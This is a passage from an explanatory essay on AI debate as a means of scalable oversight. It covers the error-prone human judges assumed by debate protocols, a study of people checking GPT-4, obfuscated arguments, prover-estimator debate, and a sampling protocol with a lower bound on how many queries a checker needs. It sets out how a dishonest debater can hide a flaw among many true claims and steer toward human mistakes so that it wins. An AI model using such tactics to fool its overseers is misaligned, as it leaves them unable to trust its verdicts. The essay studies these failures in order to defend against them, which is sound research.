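4. The verifier draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
5. Alice and Bob debate x. Bob may set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Because of the resets, Cliff can't adapt to what has happened in the debate or to the other questions he has received. Alice and Bob both continue from the snapshot, so they know what Cliff will do. Step 4 takes no human time, since the sampled questions go to Cliff and not to a person. If ε is 1%, a Cliff who keeps to the limit rejects at most about ten questions in a sample of 1,000, while one who rejects 3% of questions rejects about 30, which shows that he is over the limit.

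The difficulty is that Cliff has to know before the debate begins which answers he will want to change. Irving would prefer to build Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down its tree of sub-questions, but does not know how. One can't simply give each branch its own share of ε, because different branches can lead to the same question.

### Which questions count

Irving calls the protocol misleading as long as the distribution μ is unspecified. Two obvious candidates for μ are a natural distribution, which covers the questions people normally receive, and the induced distribution, which covers the questions trained debaters end up asking the judge.

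People may be right on 99% of natural questions and wrong on nearly all the induced ones, if the debaters steer towards the remaining 1%. If no question is more than k times as likely under the induced distribution as under the natural one, the error rate can rise from ε to at most kε. With ε = 1% and k = 100, this bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Trained debaters could easily exceed a k of 100, because they choose a few questions from an enormous number.

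People can answer unreliably even when no one is trying to mislead them. As Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) recount in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Lang and Baum wanted a neural network to learn to recognize handwritten digits by choosing images and asking people what they showed. People can easily read ordinary digits, but the algorithm typically asked about something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and their answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed. These answers were inconsistent rather than wrong in a shared way, but they show that a procedure that picks its own questions can choose ones people can't answer reliably. A debater that wins by exploiting human errors has more reason to look for them than Lang and Baum's algorithm did.

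Developers can observe the induced distribution by watching which questions trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural one. G is still an assumption under either distribution.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai raised two objections in the comments on Irving's post. The first is about how to choose ε. Irving wants assumptions that experiments can verify, but many of the questions we want people to answer have no independent source of correct answers to check theirs against.

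Irving replied with two suggestions. One is to have a sample of questions answered more carefully, for instance by teams of experts with plenty of time, and count how often the ordinary answers differ from theirs. This requires knowing μ, and Irving claims only that it gives "some purchase" on ε. It also can't detect mistakes that the experts share. The other suggestion is to increase ε until the system stops making progress on its tasks, then reduce it a little. This gives about as much protection as possible while the system still makes progress, but people may err more often than the chosen ε allows. Irving concedes that this option "isn't amazing".

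The second objection is about the questions that have robust arguments. Wei Dai replaced the human with an oracle that decides whether any given Turing machine halts, and considered a debate about whether one particular machine T halts. If μ is uniform over all Turing machines, only a tiny fraction of them are relevant to T. Bob can reject all of those and stay far below ε. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Wei Dai was unsure how well the analogy applied, and asked whether Bob chooses R after seeing the question under debate. In the version with Cliff he does, because the debate starts with x and the snapshot comes afterwards. Irving's reply does not address this objection.

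The same thing happens with human judges if μ is broad. If μ is uniform over the roughly 1.1 trillion 40-bit questions, an ε of 0.01% lets Bob rewrite 110 million answers, which is surely enough to cover every way of asking about clause 613. A μ that covered only the questions that matter for this contract would limit Bob, because each answer he rewrote would use up a noticeable part of his allowance. But G would then require that people rarely err on the very questions the debaters have selected, which is much harder to believe. The protocol needs a μ narrow enough to limit Bob but broad enough to keep G plausible, and Irving's proposal does not include a way to find one.

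### Learning from a teacher who repeats mistakes

Learning theorists faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Wrong answers easily cause errors in Angluin's method for learning which combinations of features make a clause unsound. If the judge wrongly says that a clause is still unsound without some feature, the learner drops a feature that matters from its rule, which then misclassifies many sound clauses as unsound.

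Angluin and colleagues call an error persistent if the same question always gets the same wrong answer. Repeating the question gives the learner no new information, as with Wang's cached responses, so the learner has to correct the error using answers to related questions.

In their model, an adversary chooses which questions get wrong answers, up to a limit, and the learner's running time may grow polynomially with that limit. They prove that a learner can still identify the bad combinations exactly, provided the teacher answers equivalence queries truthfully. A learner that proposes a wrong rule then receives a genuine counterexample, which can expose earlier wrong answers. If the judge called a clause sound and the teacher now presents it as an unsound clause that the rule missed, the judge was wrong.

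Angluin suggested replacing equivalence queries with tests on random clauses when the expert is human. This doesn't help when the judge is systematically wrong, because the same judge labels the clauses and repeats the same mistakes. Without some reliable source, the learner accurately learns what the judge says, including the mistakes.

An honest "I don't know" does much less damage. For the simplest rules, where a single combination of features makes a clause unsound, Angluin and colleagues give a method that needs no equivalence queries and asks at most

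nℓ + n + 1

questions, where n is the number of features and ℓ is the number of times the judge answers "I don't know". With 30 features, that is 31 questions for a judge who always knows and at most 331 for one who is unsure ten times. The resulting rule is right about every clause except possibly those that the judge is unsure about. Letting judges decline to answer is therefore cheap protection, but only against mistakes that they can feel coming.

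*Learning Fallible Deterministic Finite Automata* (Ron and Rubinfeld, 1995) allows far more errors. The expert gives persistent wrong answers at any fixed rate below one half, and a polynomial-time algorithm can still learn a finite automaton to any desired accuracy on questions drawn uniformly at random. This is possible because many different inputs leave the automaton in the same state, after which it must treat them alike, so answers about one input are evidence about the others. In *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez use a statistical test for whether two inputs lead to the same state. The test measures how often the answers about the two inputs disagree and compares that frequency with an estimate of the error rate. Their proof of convergence again assumes perfect answers to equivalence queries.

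Ron and Rubinfeld don't need that assumption, but they do need errors to be independent from one question to the next. Then a wrong answer can usually be corrected by taking the majority view across related questions. This doesn't work for a lawyer who has misunderstood the law on indemnities, because the same misunderstanding makes the answers to related questions wrong too.

### An oracle that is almost always right

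Computability theorists have asked what one can compute from an oracle whose errors become vanishingly rare. Jockusch and Schupp (2016) survey this work in *Asymptotic Density and the Theory of Computability*. A set of whole numbers has density zero if its share of the numbers below n tends to zero as n grows. The powers of two are an example, with only 20 below a million and 30 below a billion. A set is coarsely computable if some algorithm answers every membership question and the numbers it gets wrong form a set of density zero.

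The damage from such mistakes depends on where the information is. Let A be any set of numbers, and let B be the set of 2^n for every n in A. An oracle that answers no to every question about B is wrong only on powers of two, so its errors have density zero, yet its answers give no information about A. Wei Dai's second objection works the same way, since the answers that matter are a negligible share of the total.

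We can instead record A by repeating the answer for n on every number from n! to (n + 1)! − 1. The answer for 5 then appears on the 600 numbers from 120 to 719, and the answer for 9 appears more than three million times. We recover each answer by majority vote over its block. Each block is so much longer than everything before it that a wrong majority in block n would mean that nearly half of all answers up to the end of that block were wrong. If the errors have density zero, the majority can therefore be wrong for only finitely many n.

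The second method is a kind of error-correcting code, a comparison that Dzhafarov and Igusa (2014) also make in *Notions of robust information coding*. In such a code, no single bit is essential for working out too many of the others. Information without this redundancy may be impossible to recover. In *Coarse Reducibility and Algorithmic Randomness*, Hirschfeldt, Jockusch and colleagues (2015) prove that if a set A is random in a strong technical sense, anything one can compute from every copy of A whose errors have density zero can also be computed without any copy.

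These theorems are about infinitely many questions, which limits what we can learn from them about a judge. Every finite set has density zero, so a judge could be wrong about every question anyone will ever ask and still count as almost always right. Hirschfeldt and colleagues use the same fact to show that no single procedure can recover A exactly from all such copies, unless A is computable. Irving's ε-fraction avoids this by fixing the distribution μ in advance, so the older theory is mainly useful for deciding how to arrange the questions. By that theory, machines should reach each conclusion by many routes, different enough that one misunderstanding doesn't block most of them. Asking about clause 613 in 51 different wordings may provide only one route, because the judge could misunderstand the clause the same way each time.

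### Judges who have seen the AI's answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how well people check an AI that is usually right. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants went through the same steps every time:

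1. They stated how likely each answer was.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.
3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems.
5. They gave final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to research. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who had accepted every GPT-4 answer unread would have scored 75%. At 20 minutes a question, the participants' research adds up to about 1,700 hours.

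The research made people more confident in the correct answer on average. But when GPT-4 was wrong, they also became more confident in its answer, though by less than when it was right. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant who was wrong had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This was partly due to GPT-4's suggestions. For the 12 questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

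In a smaller preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with an older model. The model alone was right 75% of the time and the people using it 69%. A second group, who also saw the model argue for both answers, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's 75%.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On the study's factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 against 5.6 on average), and those who sent none did best. This suggests that many participants relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. That strategy can beat either party alone, but it catches no errors on questions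 the person can't answer, and there will be more such questions as models become more capable. The study's other task, reading comprehension under time pressure, showed no such pattern.

None of these experiments tested a debate with several rounds, and the participants were not experts in the subjects. Recchia and colleagues say that we can learn little about scalable oversight in general from their results. The results are still relevant to Irving's first suggestion for measuring ε. Extra time made people surer of some wrong answers, so a slow, careful second opinion may agree with the first because both started from what the AI said.

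The confidence results also suggest that the judge should not see the AI's answer first. This is easy to arrange in a debate about a contract, since the verifier can ask whether clause 613 is sound without mentioning who thinks so. But Recchia and colleagues warn that what people *expect* a capable system to say may also bias them. A judge who knows that the drafts are usually fine might lean towards "sound" without being told the AI's answer.

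### Working out what the judge believed

Another commenter on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley, argued that we need a much richer theory of human error than a single ε. Mistakes depend on fatigue, time pressure, skill and task difficulty. Some are close to random, while others, such as those caused by manipulation, go in a predictable direction. Irving sets aside errors whose location is known, hoping that other methods can handle them.

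Lang and Forré (2025) propose one such method in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They start from an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding the ball, and people gave it positive feedback. If we know they believed the hand was holding the ball, we can still infer from their feedback that they value grasping, and a developer can then reward actual grasping.

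In the formal model, a person values an outcome by adding up its features, each multiplied by how much the person likes it. The feedback reflects the features that the person *believes* are present. One of Lang and Forré's examples is a person rating blocks of code. The table shows what this person believes about five blocks, with invented ratings in the last column:

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
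|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Block 5 contains a vulnerability that the person missed. An AI that took the rating of 3 at face value would learn that code like this is good. Instead, we can solve for the person's values. Block 5 implies that validity is worth 3 to this person. Block 2 then implies that a syntax error is worth −2, block 3 that simplicity is worth 1, and block 1 that a vulnerability is worth −5. The true value of block 5 is therefore 3 − 5 = −2.

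The correction depends on block 1, where the person did notice the vulnerability. Without it, the first column would contain only zeros, and the ratings would fit any value for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the feedback determines the person's values for all possible outcomes if the true features of each outcome are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the person has ever believed to be present. People can therefore be wrong about many cases, as long as what they believe they have seen is varied enough.

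The method also requires knowing what the person believed, which in the example means knowing that they overlooked the vulnerability in block 5. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify human beliefs exactly. They prove that a less exact model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity within it. They suggest, but have not tested, building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, because researchers have found that simple linear maps can translate these representations into concepts that people understand. This would mean supervising one AI with a model of human mistakes derived from another, and people would have trouble checking that model in the cases where it matters.

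## What if the debaters themselves cannot find the flaw?

A debate about a contract of 1,000 clauses needs only one human judgment because the honest debater knows which clause is unsound. But a debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument for it is wrong. If it objects to a step at random, that step will almost certainly be correct, and its opponent will win the debate.

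Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that dishonest debaters can often construct arguments like this on purpose. They call them obfuscated arguments.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, which is a far harder problem. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 is prime. It picks some number X and makes two claims:

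1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false. But if it could reliably tell which one for any X, it could narrow the range until it found a factor. The dishonest debater can also split the range into a million intervals and claim that each contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the honest debater can only guess which.

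The honest debater's own argument is to prove that a primality test is reliable and then run the test. The dishonest debater can reply that one of the steps must be wrong, although it doesn't know which. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains a mistake somewhere. Nearly every step she checks in either argument is correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. Physics questions worried them more. In their experiments, people played both the debaters and the judges, and as far as they could tell, an obfuscated argument was possible for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments could also depend on many steps. Two of them already had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least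 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it isn't clear how often a strong opponent would fail to find one.

They also show how to hide a flaw in an argument in formal logic. Let F be a false statement, and let A be a statement that both debaters consider equally likely to be true or false. The dishonest debater claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, depending on A. The debater then picks another uncertain statement B and supports "A" with two new claims, "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". If A is true, both new claims are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, depending on B. The debater supports "if A, then F" in the same way with a third statement. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.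 After 20 rounds of splitting, there are 1,048,576 claims, and still only one is false.

A judge could protect herself by rejecting every long argument that depends on all its steps, but she would then reject honest ones too. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find any flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only when many of its steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions have no such argument. For example, an expert can be rightly 90% confident from long experience and still be unable to write out a justification that a layperson could check step by step.

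### A second oracle for what the machines know

The models with a single judgment oracle leave this problem out. Every party can query O, so a debater that can run the whole computation gets every answer and can find any flaw. This is realistic for a computation of a thousand steps, but not for one whose human-checkable version would be as long as a language model's entire training data. The AI may have learned shortcuts from that data that lead to the right answer quickly but that a human judge can't understand.

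*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) therefore adds a second oracle, D, for what the debaters can tell using their own heuristics. O still stands for human judgment. Each oracle can answer yes, no or "I don't know". D can answer every question that O can answer, and some that O can't. A program connects the two by breaking any question to D into steps that people can judge, though there may be a great many steps.

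In the contract example, D might be able to tell directly whether clause 613 exposes the client to unlimited liability. O might answer only narrower questions, about what one phrase means or whether one precedent applies. The debate could then have two stages:

1. A writes out its own reasoning, including the answers it got from D.
2. B points to one of these answers.
3. A breaks that answer down into steps that people can judge.
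4. B points to one of those steps, and the judge rules on it.

If A's reasoning has 1,000 steps and each breaks down into 1,000 smaller ones, the full argument has a million steps, but A writes out only 2,000. With five levels, A would write 5,000 steps instead of 10^15.

A can write "yes" or "no" where D's answer is "I don't know". Suppose A does this at every step and gets exactly one answer wrong. B also gets "I don't know" everywhere, so it can't tell which answer to dispute. To find the flaw, it would have to go through all 1,000 breakdowns, which again takes a million steps.

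Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting B test whether A knows what it claims to know. In the factoring example, B could multiply two primes it has chosen and ask a fresh copy of A about the product. If the copy wrongly claims that an interval contains no factor, B can prove it wrong. This works only if B can invent questions whose answers it knows, and A cannot distinguish them from the real ones.

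B can't always invent a solved example. A hash function scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output. Suppose each question gives a string and asks for another that, when the two are hashed together, produces a required output. If the same output is required in every question, B can't invent a solved example without doing an infeasible amount of work. If the required output can differ between questions, B can pick both strings and compute the output.

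A commenter asked why the fresh copy of A wouldn't just say "I don't know". The researchers replied that this would count against A only if the invented question was known to be about as hard as the real one, and that they had no plausible way to formalize this. They were preparing a different protocol.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into q sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim for further debate and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this for d levels, until the judge can decide the remaining question.

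Suppose Alice presents 100 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 99%. Alice is rewarded only for showing that one of Bob's estimates is too high or too low. But the sub-claim she picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. If she hides the flaw among another 100 sub-claims at the next level, his error shrinks to a hundredth of a percentage point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that neither of them can find.

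Bob might try to win by giving low probabilities to everything, so the scoring has to reward an honest Alice for exposing this:

1. Alice answers the main question. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes, and a random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. If the result matches Alice's answer, she earns 1/ρ^(d+1).
2. At level k, counting down from d, Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the answers to the sub-claims. A random draw from it produces a set of answers, and the aggregator combines them into an answer to the current claim. Alice earns 1/ρ^k times the amount by which this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability if she named the right direction. If she named the wrong one, she loses that amount.
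3. At the bottom, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. A step in the argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Without stability, Bob could defeat a correct argument that a contract with 1,000 sound clauses is acceptable. He would claim that exactly one clause is unsound and that each is equally likely to be the unsound one. This would make the contract certainly unacceptable, yet Bob would give each clause a 99.9% probability of being sound, which is off by only 0.1 percentage points. Alice could gain very little by challenging his probability for any one clause.

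If every step is ρ-stable, a large error about a claim requires either an inconsistency or an error at least 1/ρ as large about some sub-claim. Rewards are ρ times as high at each level down, so Bob can't gain by making his errors smaller as the debate goes on. If he starts with an error of ε, his total reward against an honest Alice is at least ε(ρ − 1)/ρ^(d+1) lower than if he had been truthful.

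The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and every step is ρ-stable, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however much computing power Bob has.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her average earnings to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here P is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η can be as small as desired if Bob is large enough.

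Soundness doesn't require Alice's argument to be stable, so she can't gain an advantage by choosing a delicate one. Stability does affect how useful the protocol is, because an honest Alice may lose if her only argument is delicate. A majority vote over many pieces of evidence can make a delicate argument stable, but only if the pieces are independent, which the protocol doesn't check.

### An average guarantee against a known opponent

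The soundness guarantee is an average over some distribution of questions. It shows that Alice can't earn the full reward if she often lies, but not that Bob will do well on any particular contract. This may be good enough for training, where the aim is to reward honesty in the long run, but it is less reassuring for someone deciding whether to sign a specific contract.

Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them to reduce the difference. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test works. Nobody can carry out this procedure, because every adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but training still has to find one.

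If Alice changes her strategy, Bob may need a new one. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower chooses the best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against a good reply to her current strategy.

The size of Bob is of the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

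where n is the length of a question. The exponential factor appears because Bob has to represent a probability for every combination of q answers. With nine sub-claims, 2^(3q) is about 134 million. With 99, it is about 10^89, so the theorem is useful only when Alice splits each claim into a few parts.

The theorem about equilibrium has demanding conditions too. It guarantees that Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if training comes close enough to equilibrium. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 1%, that is more than 95% of questions. But the guarantee then requires that Alice be unable to answer the sub-claims on no more than one question in 409,600, and the same limit applies to questions where her argument is unstable. Trained models might do well under weaker conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

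### Measuring how well errors can hide

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for every individual question. It uses a decomposition tree with the main question at the top. Every question above the bottom level splits into q sub-questions, and the aggregator combines their answers. After d levels, the judge can answer each remaining question directly. The full tree has q^d of these bottom questions, or leaves, but Alice writes out only the parts that the debate visits.

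Wrong answers matter at a step only if together they could change its conclusion. Li and colleagues call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing all the answers in the set reverses the conclusion. When Alice says that all 1,000 clauses of a contract are sound, each clause is a sensitive block by itself. When she says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and the aggregator is a majority vote, 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, because that would leave 49 papers and a majority needs 50.

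The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the solution of a linear program, which is a problem of maximizing or minimizing a sum subject to linear inequalities. Give each sensitive block S a weight w_S of at least zero, so that for every sub-claim, the blocks containing it have a total weight of at most 1. The largest possible total weight of all the blocks is

ρ = max Σ w_S, where Σ w_S over the blocks containing i is at most 1 for every sub-claim i

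Someone who wants to hide errors faces this problem. She can pick one block S at random, with probability w_S/ρ, and answer every sub-claim in it wrongly. Her conclusion is then always wrong, but each answer is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ, so she can hide errors better when ρ is larger. It follows from the definitions that a step is ρ-stable, in the sense of prover-estimator debate, exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ.

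Every linear program has a counterpart, called its dual, with the same solution. Here, the dual gives a weight t_i of at least zero to each *sub-claim*, so that every sensitive block contains a total weight of at least 1:

ρ = min Σ t_i, where Σ t_i over the sub-claims in S is at least 1 for every sensitive block S

Someone looking for errors faces this problem. The weights show where to look, because any combination of errors that changes the conclusion must include at least one in the places they indicate.

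For the 99 papers, we can give each of the 66 supporting papers a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 supporting papers, so its weight is at least 1. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9, and no smaller total is possible because spreading weight evenly over all groups of 17 supporting papers gives the same total in the first program. As the number of papers grows, with two thirds still supporting the claim, the smallest total approaches 4.

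In the contract, every clause is a sensitive block on its own, so each needs a weight of 1. The total weight ρ is therefore N, or 1,000 for 1,000 clauses.

This measure also covers the robust computations of Chen and colleagues, whose output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In a step with q answers, every sensitive block must therefore contain more than εq of them. If each answer has weight 1/(εq), every block has weight greater than 1 and the total weight is 1/ε, so ρ is at most 1/ε.

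The linear program can do better than this even spread. Changing any 16 of the 99 answers leaves the majority intact, so ε is about 16% and the bound is 6.2. The true value is 3.9 because Bob gains nothing by checking the 33 papers that Alice doesn't rely on. A low ρ doesn't imply robustness. If Alice rejects a contract solely because clause 613 is unsound, changing that one answer reverses her verdict. But ρ is 1 because the clause is the only sensitive block, so Bob knows to check it.

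### Bob picks a sub-claim at random

Before the debate, the developer sets a limit on ρ. The debate then proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits it into q sub-claims and states an answer to each. If the aggregator doesn't turn these answers into the one she is defending, she loses.
3. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If the solution is above the limit, Alice loses.
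4. Otherwise, Bob picks sub-claim i with probability t_i / Σ t_j, and they return to step 2 with that sub-claim as the question.
5. After d levels, the judge answers the question that is left. Alice wins if her answer matches, and otherwise Bob wins.

Bob has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but he never has to know whether any sub-claim is true. Understanding the dependence could be hard when the aggregator is complicated, because it may have exponentially many sensitive blocks, but for AND and majority vote the weights take one line of arithmetic to compute.

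With a limit of 4, Alice can't rely on a majority of 50 out of 99, because a single mistake would overturn it and ρ is therefore 50. She needs at least 66 papers supporting her, since with 65, ρ would be 65/16, or just over 4. The table shows how ρ determines Bob's chance of picking a false sub-claim when Alice's conclusion is false.

| What Alice claims | Fewest wrong answers that would reverse it | ρ | Bob's chance, at least |
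|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support the conclusion | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 1,000 clauses are sound | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Clause 613 is unsound, so the contract fails | 1 | 1 | 100% |

These chances follow from a short proof. Suppose Alice is defending a false answer and has passed both checks. Consider the set of sub-claims that she has answered wrongly:

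1. The set can't be empty. If all her sub-answers were right, the aggregator would have produced the right answer to the question.
2. The set is a sensitive block, because reversing exactly these answers gives the truth and changes the conclusion.
3. Its weight in the dual program is therefore at least 1, while the total weight is at most ρ. So Bob picks a sub-claim from this set with probability at least 1/ρ.

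If he does, Alice has to defend another false answer one level down, and the same argument applies again. After d levels, the probability that she loses is at least

ρ^−d

whatever she does. An honest Alice always wins, provided she can answer the sub-claims and there is a decomposition tree within the limit.

Suppose every claim rests on 99 sub-claims and there are five levels, so the tree has 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, leaves. If ρ is 4 at every step, Bob's chance of catching a false claim in one debate is at least 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 debates raise his chance of catching it at least once to 99%. If each of the judge's answers takes three minutes, judging those debates would take about 236 hours, compared with about 475 million hours to judge every leaf. In each debate, Alice gives 5 × 99 = 495 answers to sub-claims.

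But these savings come from repeating the debate many times. In a single debate, a liar may still win with probability 1,023/1,024, while an honest Alice always wins. The difference in reward is about 0.1 percentage points, so training needs a great many debates before honesty clearly earns more reward. Prover-estimator debate has a similarly small difference, because its rewards are also proportional to a power of 1/ρ.

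Li and colleagues improve the type of guarantee. Bob uses the same sampling rule whatever strategy Alice uses, so training doesn't have to find a special reply to hers. This makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the opponent does. The guarantee also holds on each individual question and doesn't require Bob to represent 2^99 combinations of answers.

### Why a black box allows nothing better

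Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can substantially improve on ρ^d if it can learn about human judgment only by querying O. To make the result as strong as possible, they treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker. This checker sees the entire tree at the start, can talk to Alice without limit, and can make up to m queries to O, choosing each one based on earlier answers.

Suppose every step of the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and no two leaves ask the same question. The proof constructs a second judge for whom the correct verdict is different, although the checker will rarely notice:

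1. For each leaf, find the probability that the checker asks about it. These probabilities add up to at most m.
2. Treat the whole tree as one function of its leaves. Its fractional block sensitivity is at least ρ^d. To reverse the top answer, one reverses a block of sub-claims, and to reverse each of those, one reverses a block below it, so the sensitivities multiply.
3. By the first linear program, there is a way to choose a sensitive block of leaves at random so that each leaf is in it with probability at most ρ^−d. On average, the checker's probabilities for the leaves in the block add up to at most mρ^−d, so this is also true of at least one particular block.
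4. Let the second judge give the opposite answers on that block and agree with the first judge everywhere else.

If Alice behaves the same way in both cases, the checker can tell the judges apart only by asking about a leaf in the block, which happens with probability at most mρ^−d. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ for both judges, it needs

m ≥ (1 − 2δ)ρ^d

queries. With a sensitivity of 4 at every step, five levels and an error of 1%, that is at least 1,004. The sampling protocol takes about 4,700, so it is within a factor of five of the best possible.

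The bound counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's, so doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict it. In that protocol, the person answers one question, but Bob may have to work through all q^d leaves to find which one to ask about. In the example with 99 papers and five levels, one human judgment would be enough if Bob could make 9.5 billion accurate predictions. Sampling replaces most of that machine work with a few thousand human judgments.

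### When is the contract easy?

The contract has the worst possible sensitivity, since ρ equals the number of clauses, yet one human judgment was enough to settle the debate about it. This is possible because the lower bound applies to the total number of queries made by Bob and the judge. For 1,000 clauses and an error of 1%, that total must be at least 980, but nearly all of these queries can be Bob's own predictions of what the judge would say. If Bob can evaluate every clause, he makes 1,000 predictions, finds clause 613 and points to it.

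Now suppose a clause is sound only if 1,000 conditions hold, each of which holds only if 1,000 more do, and so on for five levels. The tree has 1,000^5 = 10^15 leaves, and ρ^d is also 10^15, so sampling is no better than reading every leaf. Bob may know from experience with other contracts that Alice is wrong to call this one acceptable, but neither of them can trace the error to a leaf.

Under the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice loses immediately if she claims that all 1,000 clauses are sound, because ρ is far above any practical limit. This blocks the obfuscated argument, but an honest Alice with a sound contract loses in the same way. She would have to find a different argument, perhaps one based on several independent reviews of the whole contract, so that no single mistake could change the conclusion. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, since they distrust any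 argument that relies on uncertain human judgments and fails if one of them is wrong. As with the robustness condition of Chen and colleagues, the restriction makes it impossible to certify some sound contracts.

### Beyond the black box

Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption. Their lower bound works because the second judge may differ from the first on any set of leaves and nowhere else. People's judgments aren't arbitrary in this way. A lawyer who finds an indemnity clause unsound will probably say the same of a similar clause elsewhere in the contract, and a reviewer who rejects one paper from a careless laboratory will look harder at the next. If Bob knew such patterns, he could concentrate on the likely errors and might need far fewer than ρ^d queries. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers only protocols that must work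 for every possible judge.

Opening the black box completely, as the proof of IP = PSPACE does, would essentially require reading the code that implements human judgment, which Li and colleagues think implausible. They suggest either finding a weaker assumption about the oracle that still helps, or using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on her computing power. In their own work, Bob never uses this ability, because he chooses where to look based only on the structure of Alice's argument.

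## What does a proof about oracles guarantee for a trained model?

The debate theorems describe what the best strategies achieve with a fixed oracle. A developer has a particular trained model, which may not have found those strategies. Before relying on its verdict about a contract, the developer needs four claims to be true:

1. The human-checked computation would be safe if someone ran it in full. If a person examined every clause and M accepted the contract, the client could safely sign.
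2. When the debaters play optimally, the debate gives the same verdict as M^O.
3. Training produces debaters that play close to optimally.
4. The model behaves in use as it did at the end of training.

The oracle theorems prove only that the debate matches M^O under optimal play, and only for the problems each protocol covers. Whether people's answers lead to safe contracts depends on the people and the contracts, whether training finds good strategies depends on the learning algorithm, and whether behavior carries over depends on how the model responds to unfamiliar inputs. If each of these four claims independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be 66%. Proving one of them would raise it to 73%.

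The theorems are some help in training, since the honest strategies in the protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues win without needing unlimited computation. But the existence of such a strategy doesn't mean training will find it.

### What training has to find

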